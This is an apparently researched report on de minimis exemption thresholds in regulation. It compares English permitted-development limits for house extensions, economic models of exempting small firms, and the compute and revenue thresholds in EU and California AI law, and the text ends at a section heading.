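# De minimis exemptions in AI rules: sparing trivial uses without opening loopholes

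## What exemption thresholds are and why rules have them

A de minimis exemption excludes cases from a rule because they are too trivial for the law to act on. Most such exemptions use an exemption threshold, which is the value of some measure, such as number of staff, floor area, weight or computing power, below which the rule does not apply. Governments have long used thresholds in tax, planning, customs and employment law, and since 2023 they have also used them in rules on artificial intelligence (AI).

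### Two small cases

The owners of a detached house in England plan a single-storey extension that reaches 3.5 metres into the back garden. Larger building projects need planning permission from the local council, but this one counts as permitted development, the United Kingdom's term for building work that national rules allow without an individual planning application. The 2019 version of *Permitted development rights for householders*, a technical guide from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, sets out the limits. A rear extension can be up to 4 metres deep on a detached house and 3 metres on any other house, as long as it is no more than 4 metres high and meets some further conditions. Outside protected land such as national parks, the limits rise to 8 and 6 metres if the owner first notifies the council, which gives the neighbours a chance to object. If the council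 has not decided after 42 days, building can start. Deeper extensions need planning permission. The Ministry says the exemption exists because an application would be "out of proportion with the impact of works carried out".

A volunteer at an amateur football club might add a chatbot to the club's website to answer questions about training times, subscriptions and which pitch to go to. The chatbot runs on a large commercial language model through a paid online service, and perhaps two hundred people use it. A law might require anyone who offers an AI system to the public to register it, write a risk assessment and keep technical documentation. Its drafters would have been thinking of systems that screen job applicants or loan requests, but without an exemption the law would also cover the volunteer.

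Some of the cost of dropping the exemption for extensions is on record. In February 2025 a minister told a Commons committee that the government was raising the fee for an application to extend a single house from £258 to £528, to meet what councils spend on deciding one (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Town and Country Planning Fees for Applications Deemed Applications Requests*, 2025). The fee has been £548 since 1 April 2026, according to North Warwickshire Borough Council's *Planning Fees and Increase on 1 April 2026*. The owner also pays for drawings and waits for a decision. The fee probably still doesn't cover the council's costs. The government's *Fees for planning applications* cites a survey of councils from August and September 2025 in which no planning fee covered the full cost of a decision, and the smallest shortfall was 18%. If that is a share of the cost, each £528 application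 cost a council at least £644. The planning consultancy DHA Planning expects a new schedule, aimed at recovering about 90% of costs, to take effect on 8 December 2026 if Parliament approves it.

The extra applications would do good only where a council refused a plan or got it changed. The government factsheet *Planning applications in England* shows that councils granted 87% of the applications they decided between January and March 2026. Householder cases made up 49% of the decisions, or 33,500, and most of these were presumably for works that already exceed the permitted limits. Smaller works would very likely pass at a higher rate. The 87% figure understates what review achieves, since owners draw up plans they expect to pass, but the limits on permitted development shape plans in the same way with almost no administrative work. Requiring an application for every small extension would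 create a lot of paperwork, nearly all of it for plans that would be approved, and would take planning officers away from the housing estates and warehouses where their judgement matters more.

Nobody has comparable figures for the football club, but the same reasoning applies. Requiring the paperwork would spare the public an occasional wrong kick-off time, but the volunteer would lose several weekends to it or, more likely, take the bot down. The regulator would receive thousands of near-identical filings and have less time for the hiring systems.

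### The basic terms

Both rules exist because of externalities, which are harms that an activity causes to people who have no part in it. The owners choose and pay for the extension, but the neighbour who loses the evening light has no say. If the chatbot gives a stranger a player's home address, the player suffers the harm. Planning law deals mostly with harms of this kind and largely leaves owners free to change their own kitchens as they like.

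Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a £50,000 loss has an expected harm of £50, the same as a certain loss of £50. Where obeying a rule costs more than the expected harm it removes, an exemption leaves people better off overall. The break-even point for a threshold is the size of activity at which the two are equal. Small activities do not always have small expected harms, because they can carry a tiny chance of a very large loss. A one-in-a-million chance of a £1 billion disaster has an expected harm of £1,000.

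Inspectors can't measure expected harm directly, so rule writers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Depth in metres, for example, stands in for the light a neighbour loses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, discusses practical tests for a good proxy. The regulated party should know the figure early enough to act on it, people should agree on how to measure it, and outsiders should be able to check it. Depth does well on all three tests because the owner knows it before digging and the neighbour can see it over the fence. An earlier AI rule in New York did badly on the last test. It left companies to decide whether it covered them, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

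Compliance cost is what it costs a regulated party to obey a rule. It is fixed if it does not grow with the party's size. For example, an owner pays a planning fee of £548 whether the extension is large or small. The minister put the fee at less than 1% of typical development costs, but it would be 11% of the cost of a £5,000 lean-to. (A lower fee of £272 for small-scale works in the grounds of a house reduces this effect a little.) Fixed costs are the main reason why rules burden small parties more than large ones.

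A threshold can also impose the whole cost of a rule at a single point. In the United States, as Bommasani and colleagues note, the workplace safety regulator partly exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. An employer who hires an eleventh person must keep logs for all eleven. Economists call such a threshold a notch, meaning that a party slightly above it is much worse off than one just below. Income tax bands mostly avoid notches, because the higher rate applies only to income above the line. Where a notch is steep enough to matter, one would expect bunching, an unusual number of parties just below the threshold. In this example, there would be too many firms with ten employees and too few with eleven.

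Some parties avoid a threshold by splitting, which means dividing one activity into parts that each fall under it. A homeowner might, for example, extend a house by four metres one year and five metres the next. An aggregation rule counters this by counting related parts together. Under England's planning rules, when a new extension joins an old one, the limits apply to the "total enlargement". The Ministry's guide uses this same example, in which the extensions total nine metres and exceed the eight-metre limit, so the owner needs permission. The baseline is the house as it stood on 1 July 1948, or as first built if it is newer, so selling the house does not reset the count. A separate limit stops extensions and outbuildings together from covering more than half of the land around the original house.

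### The two errors

Every threshold burdens some harmless uses and exempts some harmful ones. An 8.5-metre rear extension on a farmhouse needs planning permission even if there is no neighbour in sight, but a three-metre extension on a terraced house needs none, even though it can darken the room next door. An AI law that exempted any service with fewer than a thousand users would exempt the football club's fixtures bot, but it would also exempt a bot with forty users that another volunteer had set up to advise teenage boxers on losing weight before a fight.

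A threshold exempts some harmful uses and burdens some harmless ones because, as Bommasani and colleagues put it, most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a sharp boundary. They add that any threshold has to rest on what people can measure, even where they can't measure the risk itself. Raising the threshold exempts more harmful uses, and lowering it burdens more harmless ones. Only a better proxy for risk reduces both errors at once, and better proxies tend to be harder to measure.

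Company size is a proxy that can fail badly in both directions. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built highly influential models as a small firm, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look modest by headcount. A threshold based on staff numbers could miss all of them, yet it would catch large companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise against using ordinary measures of company size in AI rules, though they accept that exemptions by headcount or revenue may suit a government that wants to shelter start-ups.

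Tax law offers evidence that the second error can go unnoticed for years. In a review in the online law journal Jotwell, Kristin Hickman (2021) admitted that she had always thought of small tax exemptions as fairly harmless, like the one that spares employers from reporting free bagels in the break room as staff income. She changed her mind after reading Leigh Osofsky and Kathleen DeLaney Thomas, who found that some exemptions grow well beyond their intended size through unforeseen consequences or generous interpretation. They also found that others come from lobbying and help only sophisticated taxpayers with complicated transactions. Osofsky and Thomas would keep the exemptions, but want lawmakers to weigh the costs and benefits of each one and index the amounts to inflation.

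Indexing matters because the effect of a fixed threshold changes over time. Inflation shrinks the real value of a tax exemption fixed in dollars, so the tax burdens more and more trivial cases. A threshold set in computing power can instead exempt increasingly capable models, because more efficient training methods let engineers get more capability from the same computation.

### The maxim

The name comes from the Latin maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". *Uwagi historyczno-prawne na temat maksymy 'De minimis non curat lex'* (Korporowicz, 2019) traces it to English common law rather than Roman law. The jurist Bracton expressed the idea in the thirteenth century when discussing tenants who damaged the land they held, and the familiar wording appears in a Court of Common Pleas judgment of 1490. *De Minimis Non Curat Lex* (Miller, 2024) also dates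 the maxim to the late Middle Ages, and adds that it is untrue because much of the law deals with little things. In the eighteenth century, Blackstone gave the example of damage worth twelve pence, for which a landlord could recover nothing.

In modern English law, a truly trivial departure from a rule counts as compliance. ICLR's glossary entry *De minimis non curat lex* illustrates the limits of this principle with a 2012 Court of Appeal case about a migrant who fell about two months short of the five years' residence he needed. The court held that this was a near miss, not a trivial departure. Under the maxim, a judge decides after the event what is trivial, without a set number, whereas a threshold sets the number in advance. Both raise the problem of who decides what is trivial. Bentham, in *Of the Influence of Time and Place in Matters of Legislation*, complained that the courts of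 equity turned away claims of ten pounds or less as trifles, when such a sum could support a family for half a year.

### Who and what the AI rules cover

AI law divides responsibility mainly between the provider, which makes a system or model available, and the deployer, which uses it in its own activity. In the football example, the company that sells access to the language model is a provider and the club is a deployer. The volunteer's position is less clear, because someone who builds a bot on another company's model and offers it to the public may count as the bot's provider. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want different duties for a model's original developer and for those who modify it later.

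In this report, a hobbyist is a person who builds, modifies or runs AI systems unpaid and for their own interest, outside any business. Hobbyists can be providers, since many download an openly published model, adjust it with their own data and post the result for others. A small-scale deployer is a person or organisation, such as a club, a corner shop or a one-person accountancy practice, that uses somebody else's system in an activity that reaches few people.

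The most common threshold in AI law so far is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act treats models trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as posing systemic risk by default, though the regulator can also consider other factors, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, used a threshold ten times as high. A California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 set its threshold at $100 million in training costs.

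Compute is a useful proxy because a developer can estimate it before training begins, which is impossible for a model's test results or number of users, and data centre operators may be able to verify it. But it doesn't measure how people use the model. It is also hard to total, because developers now train small models on the output of large ones, and it is unclear how much of the large model's computation should count. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute may work best as a simple first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. It does little to distinguish between deployers. The football club and a hospital that buys a diagnostic system both have zero training compute, because neither trained a model.

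### Four positions and three questions

People who accept that a rule should spare trivial uses take four positions on how to do it. The first is to exempt by the size of the firm or the model, which is simple and takes account of fixed compliance costs. The second is to set limits on the activity itself that serve as a proxy for its effect on other people, as the four-metre rule does for extensions. The third, favoured by those who distrust fixed lines, is to have an official or a court judge each use on its facts, in the spirit of the maxim. The fourth is to exempt nobody completely but give small parties lighter duties, such as a short notice in place of a full assessment. The choice depends largely on three questions: whether small uses do small harm, both singly and in very large numbers; how far regulated parties shrink or split to stay below a threshold; and whether rules against splitting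 work. Exemption by size depends most on small uses doing small harm. Limits on the activity can work even if that harm is not small, provided they track it more closely than size does, but they too fail if people can easily split a large activity into small ones and no aggregation rule catches them.

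## The case for exempting small firms and small models

People who want to exempt small firms and small models mostly argue that complying with a rule costs a small firm almost as much as it costs a large one, while the small firm's compliance prevents much less harm.

### Fixed costs

In *Does Size Matter?* (2004), the American law professor Steven Bradford sets out the case for exempting small firms in detail. He imagines an agency that limits how high basketball shoes can let players jump, because players hurt themselves when they land. Every maker has to read the rule and redesign its shoes, which costs the same whether it sells a thousand pairs or a million. Only the cost of extra materials grows with sales.

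Complying with a rule often takes a small firm nearly as much work as a large one. A company that sells $1 million of securities in the United States has to prepare nearly the same disclosure document as one that sells $100 million. A jewellery company with 90 employees told a Senate committee that it had spent $4,000 rewriting its application form and job descriptions after Congress passed a law on disability discrimination. An employer that hires ten assistants a year has to write the same job description as one that hires an assistant every ten years.

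A rule's benefit, however, grows with the amount of activity it covers. A minimum wage helps more people at a firm with a thousand workers than at a firm with five. Bradford concludes that almost every rule has a size below which it costs more than it is worth, even if the rule does a lot of good overall.

The size of the difference in practice is harder to establish. Bradford cites an estimate by Mark Crain and Thomas Hopkins that firms with fewer than twenty employees spent $6,975 per employee on obeying federal rules in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that represents small firms, paid for that study and many others like it. Some of the studies rely on what firms say they spend, and firms have a reason to exaggerate. But many of the rules already exempted small firms in whole or in part, which reduces the measured difference. In 1986,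 William Brock and David Evans found no substantial economies of scale in pollution control, and they suggested exemptions as one explanation. Bradford would not rely on any single study, but most of them find that small firms spend proportionally more.

Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson (2011), in *Tax policy and the missing middle*, reach a similar conclusion about taxes. In their model, the tax authority bears a fixed cost for each firm it taxes, because it has to check the books of a corner shop as well as those of a supermarket chain. If the tax from an industry only slightly exceeds the cost of collecting it, the best policy is to exempt firms below some level of output. Some larger firms will then cut their output to qualify, and no firm will produce an amount just above the threshold. This gap in firm sizes is the "missing middle" of the title.

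A very low exemption makes things worse in this model. If only a handful of firms find it worth shrinking to qualify, they lose about as much profit as they save in tax, and the authority loses the tax they used to pay.

The result is theoretical, and it applies only in part to harmful activities. Tax authorities can ignore small firms because large ones pay most of the tax. In Kenya, according to a report that Dharmapala and his co-authors cite, 0.4% of business taxpayers pay 61% of the revenue. Harm may not be so concentrated. A government can also replace lost tax by charging others slightly more, but charging a large factory more does not protect people who live next to a small one.

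### The break-even size

The fixed-cost argument leads to a simple formula for where to draw the line. Suppose that a rule costs each firm a fixed amount *C* and avoids harm worth *b* on each unit the firm produces. For a firm that produces *q* units, the rule avoids harm worth *b* × *q*. Exempting the firm makes sense as long as this is less than the cost:

*b* × *q* < *C*, which means *q* < *C* / *b*

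If a rule costs each firm £2,000 and avoids £4 of harm per unit, the break-even size is 2,000 / 4, or 500 units. For a firm that makes 300 units, the rule would avoid £1,200 of harm at a cost of £2,000, so exempting the firm would save £800. For a firm that makes 800 units, the rule would avoid £3,200 of harm, so exempting the firm would lose £1,200.

*b* is only the harm that the rule removes. If each unit does £5 of harm without the rule and £1 with it, *b* is £4. Bradford's version of the formula also includes costs that grow with output. If obeying the rule costs a further £1.50 per unit, the gain per unit falls to £2.50 and the break-even size rises to 800 units. If the extra cost is more than £4 per unit, the rule isn't worth having for a firm of any size.

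The formula gives very different break-even sizes for different AI systems. Suppose that registering a chatbot and assessing its risks costs £2,000 a year. If this avoids a penny of harm per user at the football club, where the worst outcome is usually a wrong kick-off time, the break-even size is 200,000 users. If it avoids £50 of harm per user for the bot that advises teenage boxers on losing weight, the break-even size is 40 users, which is how many that bot has. These amounts are invented, but no single user threshold would suit both bots.

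Bradford considers several objections, including the argument by Richard Pierce, another law professor, that small firms cause more than their share of the harm that rules aim to prevent. If regulating small firms therefore avoids twice as much harm, or £8 per unit, the break-even size falls to 250 units. Ralph Nader and other critics of big business hold the opposite view. If regulating small firms avoids only £2 of harm per unit, the break-even size rises to 1,000. Bradford argues that a break-even size exists in either case, as long as part of the cost is fixed.

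He takes the cost of the exemption itself more seriously. The regulator has to write and police it, and every firm has to find out whether it qualifies. If this comes to £400 for each exempt firm, the exemption is worthwhile only when it saves more than £400, and the break-even size falls from 500 units to 400. If it comes to £2,000, no exemption is worth having. These costs matter for AI because one law may set its threshold by staff, another by revenue and a third by computing power, and a volunteer who needs a lawyer to confirm that the club is exempt gains little from the exemption.

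The fixed cost can also fall. Bradford mentions firms that sell standard pension plans to small employers, spreading the cost of designing one plan over many customers. An AI company could similarly give each customer a ready-made risk assessment. If that reduced the cost from £2,000 to £200, the break-even size would drop from 500 units to 50.

In Bradford's account, a firm's inability to pay is not a reason for an exemption. The case for exempting it depends on its cheapest response to the rule, which is sometimes to close. Suppose a firm makes 400 units and earns a profit of £1,000. The simple formula would exempt it, since obeying the rule would cost £2,000 and avoid only £1,600 of harm. But the firm would shut down rather than obey, losing its £1,000 profit and ending all £2,000 of the harm it does. If its customers can buy the same thing elsewhere at the same price, and closing has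 no other costs, society is £1,000 better off if the rule applies.

Firms can also merge. In Bradford's example, each of five small firms would spend 100 to comply with a rule that produces a benefit of 90 per firm. If they merged, they could comply for 350 and produce a benefit of 450. Even if merging costs 50, applying the rule leaves a net gain of 50.

### Exempt firms and the harm they attract

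The formula takes each firm's output as given. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, drops this assumption and finds the case for exempting small firms much less clear. Exempt firms can cause more than their share of harm because the rule does not apply to them. They also avoid compliance costs, which gives them an advantage over regulated firms and shifts harmful activity towards them.

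Kaplow, who teaches at Harvard, cites research by Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson suggesting that production in the United States moved to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that air quality suffered. He adds that small firms often have less to fear from lawsuits, because a company with few assets can't pay large damages. Similarly, if a new AI law led a large vendor to stop selling a risky hiring tool, several exempt five-person companies might start selling one.

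In Kaplow's model, some firms produce more cheaply than others. The government can see each firm's output but not its efficiency, and it applies the rule to every firm above an output limit. The most efficient firms produce more than the limit and obey the rule. Firms of middling efficiency would otherwise produce more than the limit but stop exactly at it. The least efficient firms would produce less than the limit anyway.

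Raising the limit lets firms that had kept their output at the old limit expand. It also tempts some regulated firms to cut their output to become exempt. Kaplow shows that this second effect can be good or bad.

Suppose again that a unit does £5 of harm without the rule and £1 with it, and that firms making up to 500 units are exempt. A firm that makes 600 units under the rule does £600 of harm. If it cuts its output to 500 and stops obeying the rule, it does £2,500 of harm. But a firm that makes 3,000 units under the rule does £3,000 of harm, so the same change would reduce its harm to £2,500.

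A firm on the point of switching saves exactly as much on compliance as it loses in profit on the units it no longer sells. These amounts cancel out, so this comparison includes only the change in harm.

The model has several implications for where the line should go:

- The more harm each exempt unit does, the lower the line should be.
- The more harm each regulated unit still does, the higher the line should generally be, because the rule achieves less and there is more to gain when regulated firms shrink.
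- Higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher line. In the simple formula, doubling the cost doubles the break-even size.
- The best exemption can be no exemption at all, however expensive the rule is. This can happen when exempt firms do more harm than their output is worth, so that society gains if those that can't afford to comply close.

Kaplow's model assumes a fixed price, harm proportional to output, and a government with no administrative costs of its own. He doesn't apply it to data, so it shows which way the exemption threshold should move but doesn't give a figure. Under both his model and Bradford's simpler formula, the threshold falls when each exempt unit does more harm, and generally rises when each regulated unit still does more. As the cost rises, Bradford's formula would exempt more firms, while in Kaplow's model the effect depends on how much harm the exempt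 firms would do and how many others would join them.

Kaplow also shows that the government would not need a carefully chosen threshold if it taxed each unit of output for the harm it causes, at one rate for regulated firms and a higher rate for exempt ones. Firms would then choose efficiently whether to follow the rule. AI regulators have no such tax, so they have to rely on thresholds.

### The size tests in AI law

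Lawmakers have tried measuring the size of AI firms by staff and revenue, and the size of AI models by the cost and computing power of training them.

The EU's AI Act gives lighter terms to small and medium-sized enterprises, which the EU defines as firms with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or assets of up to €43 million. In 2026 the EU extended much of this relief to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million. Colorado's 2024 AI law excused some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from certain duties, but the state has since dropped that exemption.

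California uses both compute and revenue thresholds. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Only those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million have to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Smaller developers of such models still have to report serious safety incidents.

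The EU sets two thresholds for training compute. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, using more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is a sign that a model is general-purpose, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must also test it and reduce its risks.

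| Rule | Measure | Threshold | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Training compute | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Suggests a general-purpose model, with duties to document it |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with further duties |
| California SB 53 | Training compute | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Duties for developers of frontier models |
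| California SB 53 | Annual revenue, for developers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | $500 million | Duty to publish a safety framework |
| EU AI Act, since 2026 | Staff, with turnover or assets | 750 staff | End of the relief for smaller firms |

Some proposals for international treaties set much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI development, four of which give numbers for theirs. Two of these, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, would ban training above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and require a licence above 10<sup>25</sup>. A proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor it above 10<sup>22</sup>.

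Even the Scher proposal leaves small clusters of chips unregistered, with monitoring starting above the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies use for training. The other two would license clusters above 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at peak, so a cluster of 16 running without a pause could reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The exemption therefore does little to weaken the rules as long as nobody combines many small clusters.

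### How well staff and revenue track harm

Bradford argues that any measure of size should rise with the benefit of applying the rule. Hours worked are a good measure for a minimum wage, and tonnes discharged for a pollution rule. Where the right quantity is hard to measure, he would accept a substitute that closely tracks it, such as a factory's sales in place of its emissions.

The number of employees is a poor guide to how many people a software company's product could hurt. WhatsApp had 55 employees and about 450 million monthly users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014. A company can add users to a chatbot by renting more computers and may not need to hire anyone. Staff numbers are more useful for judging whether a company can spare someone to fill in forms.

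Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California against ordinary measures of company size, recommend choosing thresholds that fit the purpose of the rule. The threshold should depend on what a model can do in tests if the law is meant to prevent misuse, and on how widely people use the model if the concern is large-scale disruption. California adopted its $500 million revenue test three months after their report, but applies it only to developers who have already passed the compute threshold.

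Some of the strongest support for revenue-based thresholds comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm whose investments in AI start-ups are worth more if a law exempts those start-ups. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) set out the firm's view in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*.

Their criticism of thresholds based on training cost is nevertheless a good one, because several companies often contribute to a single model. If one developer spends $10 million adapting a model that cost another developer $40 million to train, it isn't obvious whether the new model cost $10 million or $50 million. They also discuss a DeepSeek model built on one of Meta's Llama models. They estimate that its final training run cost less than $1,000, but that all the research behind it cost Meta and DeepSeek closer to $1 billion. The model could fall far below a $100 million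 threshold or far above it, depending on what a regulator counts.

The argument for using revenue instead is weaker. Appenzeller and Perault point out that a company with a large revenue can afford lawyers and auditors, but the break-even size depends on harm avoided, not ability to pay. A developer that gives its model away may have millions of users and almost no revenue. A pure revenue test would exempt it, and under Kaplow's model risky activity would move to developers like this.

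The thresholds Appenzeller and Perault discuss also suit investors in start-ups. One is a $550 billion cutoff from a bill in Congress about competition among online platforms, and another is a $100 billion revenue threshold from a Texas proposal. In 2025, a $100 billion threshold would have covered Google, Microsoft and Meta but exempted OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were developing some of the world's most capable models. Appenzeller and Perault consider a $5 million threshold proposed in Colorado too low because it would cover many start-ups. California's $500 million threshold lies between the Colorado and Texas figures, and a developer that has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a model and has that much revenue can easily pay for a written safety framework.

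### How well compute tracks harm

Training compute is more closely related to what a model can do, but it leaves out inference, the computing used to run the model after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them addresses inference. SB 53 counts the computing used for training and for later changes to the model, but not for everyday use.

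This gap matters more now that developers improve a model's answers by letting it work for longer or try the same problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training if the model answered in a single pass would take only 10<sup>24</sup> if it could make repeated attempts. The second model would fall below both California's threshold and the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although it could do the same things as the first. Bommasani and colleagues add that models for different kinds of material, such as text and images, need very different amounts of training compute, so the same figure doesn't mean the same thing for all of them.

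Training compute also leaves out the number of users, which would fit Bradford's test better. The EU already uses this measure for online platforms, which face extra scrutiny once they have 45 million monthly users there. But a developer only learns the number after release, when it is too late to change how it trained the model. If anyone can download the model, the developer may never learn the number.

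Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms but reply that compute is still easier to measure than any proposed alternative. Engineers largely agree on how to count it, whereas two laboratories could test the same model for a dangerous capability and get different results.

Compute thresholds also exempt hobbyists by a wide margin. A top-end gaming graphics card performs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, so a hobbyist running one card continuously would need more than thirty years to reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the lowest threshold now in use, and more than three thousand years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. No employee count or revenue figure separates hobbyists from large developers so cleanly, and hobbyists don't need to fill in a form to find out that they are exempt. Hobbyists who adapt a large existing model need a further rule, and the EU generally treats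 them as providers only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Compute thresholds exempt people only from duties that depend on compute, so they don't help the volunteer who runs the football club's chatbot under a law about how people use AI systems.

Defenders add that governments can update the figures. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold without a new law, and lets a panel of scientists alert the Commission to a risky model that falls below the threshold. California's law requires a state department to recommend changes every year, but only the legislature can make them. Appenzeller and Perault doubt that any regulator can keep up. They note that in 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed government approval for every model with more than a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Two years later, most commercial models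 were above that size.

A regulator also has to decide whether to raise or lower the compute threshold over time. A rule meant to cover only the few most advanced models needs a threshold that rises as developers use more compute. But the threshold has to fall if the rule is meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, because better methods let developers reach that ability with less compute. A falling threshold would eventually cover small firms and then hobbyists. Compute would then no longer separate them from large developers, and the regulator would need a different reason to exempt them.

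## The case for exempting activities that barely affect others: building rules and drones

Some exemptions depend on how an activity affects other people, rather than on the staff numbers, revenue or compute of whoever carries it out. Under English building rules, a property company with 5,000 employees and a retired couple have the same right to add four metres to the back of a detached house, because the neighbour loses the same light either way. It is hard to choose limits that follow the effect closely enough, and officials have had mixed results.

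### Permission in advance

Since 1 July 1948, when the Town and Country Planning Act 1947 came into force, owners in England and Wales have needed permission for most building work and most changes in land use. Councils could not have judged every porch and garden shed, so ministers made a national order that granted permission in advance for minor works within set limits. *Permitted development, housing and health* (Callway, Roscoe and colleagues, 2024) describes the original scope as small alterations and extensions with little bearing on the wider public interest. Ministers have replaced the order several times, and the current version for England dates from 2015.

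Owners who keep within the limits can build without filling in a form or waiting for approval, but those who exceed them have no permission at all. If the limit is 4 metres and an extension is 4.3 metres deep, the council can treat the whole structure as unauthorised, not just the last 30 centimetres. This makes the limit a notch, a threshold where a small excess has a large legal effect. Councils can soften this because they only have to act when they think it worthwhile.

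The Department for Communities and Local Government, as the Ministry was then called, explained the reasoning in an impact assessment, *Extending permitted development rights for homeowners and businesses* (2013). It considered a planning application disproportionate where a development has little adverse impact, or where general limits can control the impact without case-by-case assessment. A garden shed qualifies on the first ground. The second could cover much bigger projects, provided somebody has worked out the right limits beforehand, and only that ground could justify exempting whole office blocks.

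### From volume to impact

Until 2008 the main limit on extensions was their volume. Most owners could add 70 cubic metres or 15% of the original house, whichever was greater, up to 115 cubic metres. Owners of terraced houses could add less. Volume is easy to calculate, but it is a poor guide to what a neighbour loses. If two extensions are both 3 metres high, one that is 9 metres wide and 2.6 metres deep has about the same volume, 70 cubic metres, as one that is 4 metres wide and 5.8 metres deep. If the deeper one runs along the boundary, the people next door have nearly six metres of wall beside their patio.

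The government began a review of the system in 2005. Its steering group wanted to free household works that had little or no impact on neighbours or the local environment, the Architects’ Journal (2006) reported, and to move from a volume-based approach to one based on impact. New limits on these lines took effect in England on 1 October 2008. These are the main ones for extensions today, apart from the larger single-storey depths that need notice to the council:

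| Part of the extension | Limit | Effect that it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Single storey at the rear | 4 m deep on a detached house, 3 m on others; 4 m high | Loss of light and outlook next door |
| Two storeys at the rear | 3 m deep, and at least 7 m from the boundary behind | Loss of light, overlooking |
| Eaves within 2 m of a boundary | 3 m high | A tall wall beside a neighbour's garden |
| Side extension | One storey, 4 m high, up to half the width of the original house | Loss of light, closing of gaps between houses |
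| Upper-floor side windows | Obscured glass, fixed shut below 1.7 m | Overlooking |
| Balconies and raised platforms | None | Overlooking |

The rule on eaves differs most clearly from the old approach. Moving a wall closer to the fence does not change the extension's volume, but it changes what the neighbour sees, so the permitted height drops near the boundary.

The limits still only approximate an extension's effect on neighbours. The order treats a four-metre extension the same whether it stands south of a neighbour's patio, where it can block the sun for much of the day, or north of it, where it blocks none. Surveyors could measure the light at each window, but that would bring back much of the cost that the exemption removes.

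### Adjusting for place and for objections

Ministers have partly addressed this crudeness by varying the limits by location. In national parks, conservation areas and other protected areas, an owner needs planning permission for any side extension, any rear extension of more than one storey and any new cladding.

Councils can also withdraw a right within a chosen area by making an Article 4 direction, and owners there then have to apply for planning permission. The housing minister, Matthew Pennycook, cited this power in June 2026 when he turned down calls for a new law against converting family homes into shared houses, as Loc (2026) reported in *Government rejects new HMO conversion restrictions*. The power is harder to use than his answer implies. *No Place for Place-making* (Slade, Dangerfield and colleagues, 2020) points out that a council has to demonstrate special local circumstances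 with extensive evidence, that ministers can change the direction, and that developers may challenge it in court. A council that gives less than a year's notice may also have to compensate owners. The report was written for the Town and Country Planning Association (TCPA), a charity that campaigns for stronger planning, but these hurdles are part of national law and policy.

The most inventive adjustment came in 2013. The government had proposed doubling the permitted depth of single-storey rear extensions for three years, to the present upper limits of 8 and 6 metres. A Commons committee attacked the plan, and its chair, Clive Betts, said in UK Parliament's *Government's consultation on permitted development rights for homeowners* that ministers had produced very little hard evidence and had ignored the environmental and social effects. Respondents to the public consultation complained that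 neighbours would have no say. The government kept the doubled depths but gave neighbours a way to object.

Under the procedure in Merton Council's *Larger Home Extensions* (2013), the owner sends the council a short description, a plan and the addresses of the adjoining properties. The council writes to those neighbours, who have at least 21 days to object. If none of them objects, nobody assesses the extension and the owner can build it. If one does, the council may consider only whether the effect on the amenity of the adjoining properties, such as their light, outlook and privacy, is acceptable. The owner can appeal a refusal.

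This means officials step in only where somebody who knows the site expects to lose something. A neighbour whose patio is on the sunny side has no reason to object, so the scheme accounts for differences between sites that a fixed depth limit misses. It works less well where neighbours want to avoid a quarrel, or are tenants who expect to leave soon, since the next occupier will have to live with the wall.

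The Department expected the higher limits to spare 20,000 to 40,000 householder projects a year a full application, which cost £1,190 on average to prepare and submit. It estimated that the time spent on the neighbour scheme would cost about £0.5 million a year. Its summary of costs has no figure for lost light or privacy, so the assessment is good evidence that the scheme is cheap, but not that eight metres is the right depth. The government made the larger limits permanent in 2019.

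### Zoning and the forty-four dogs

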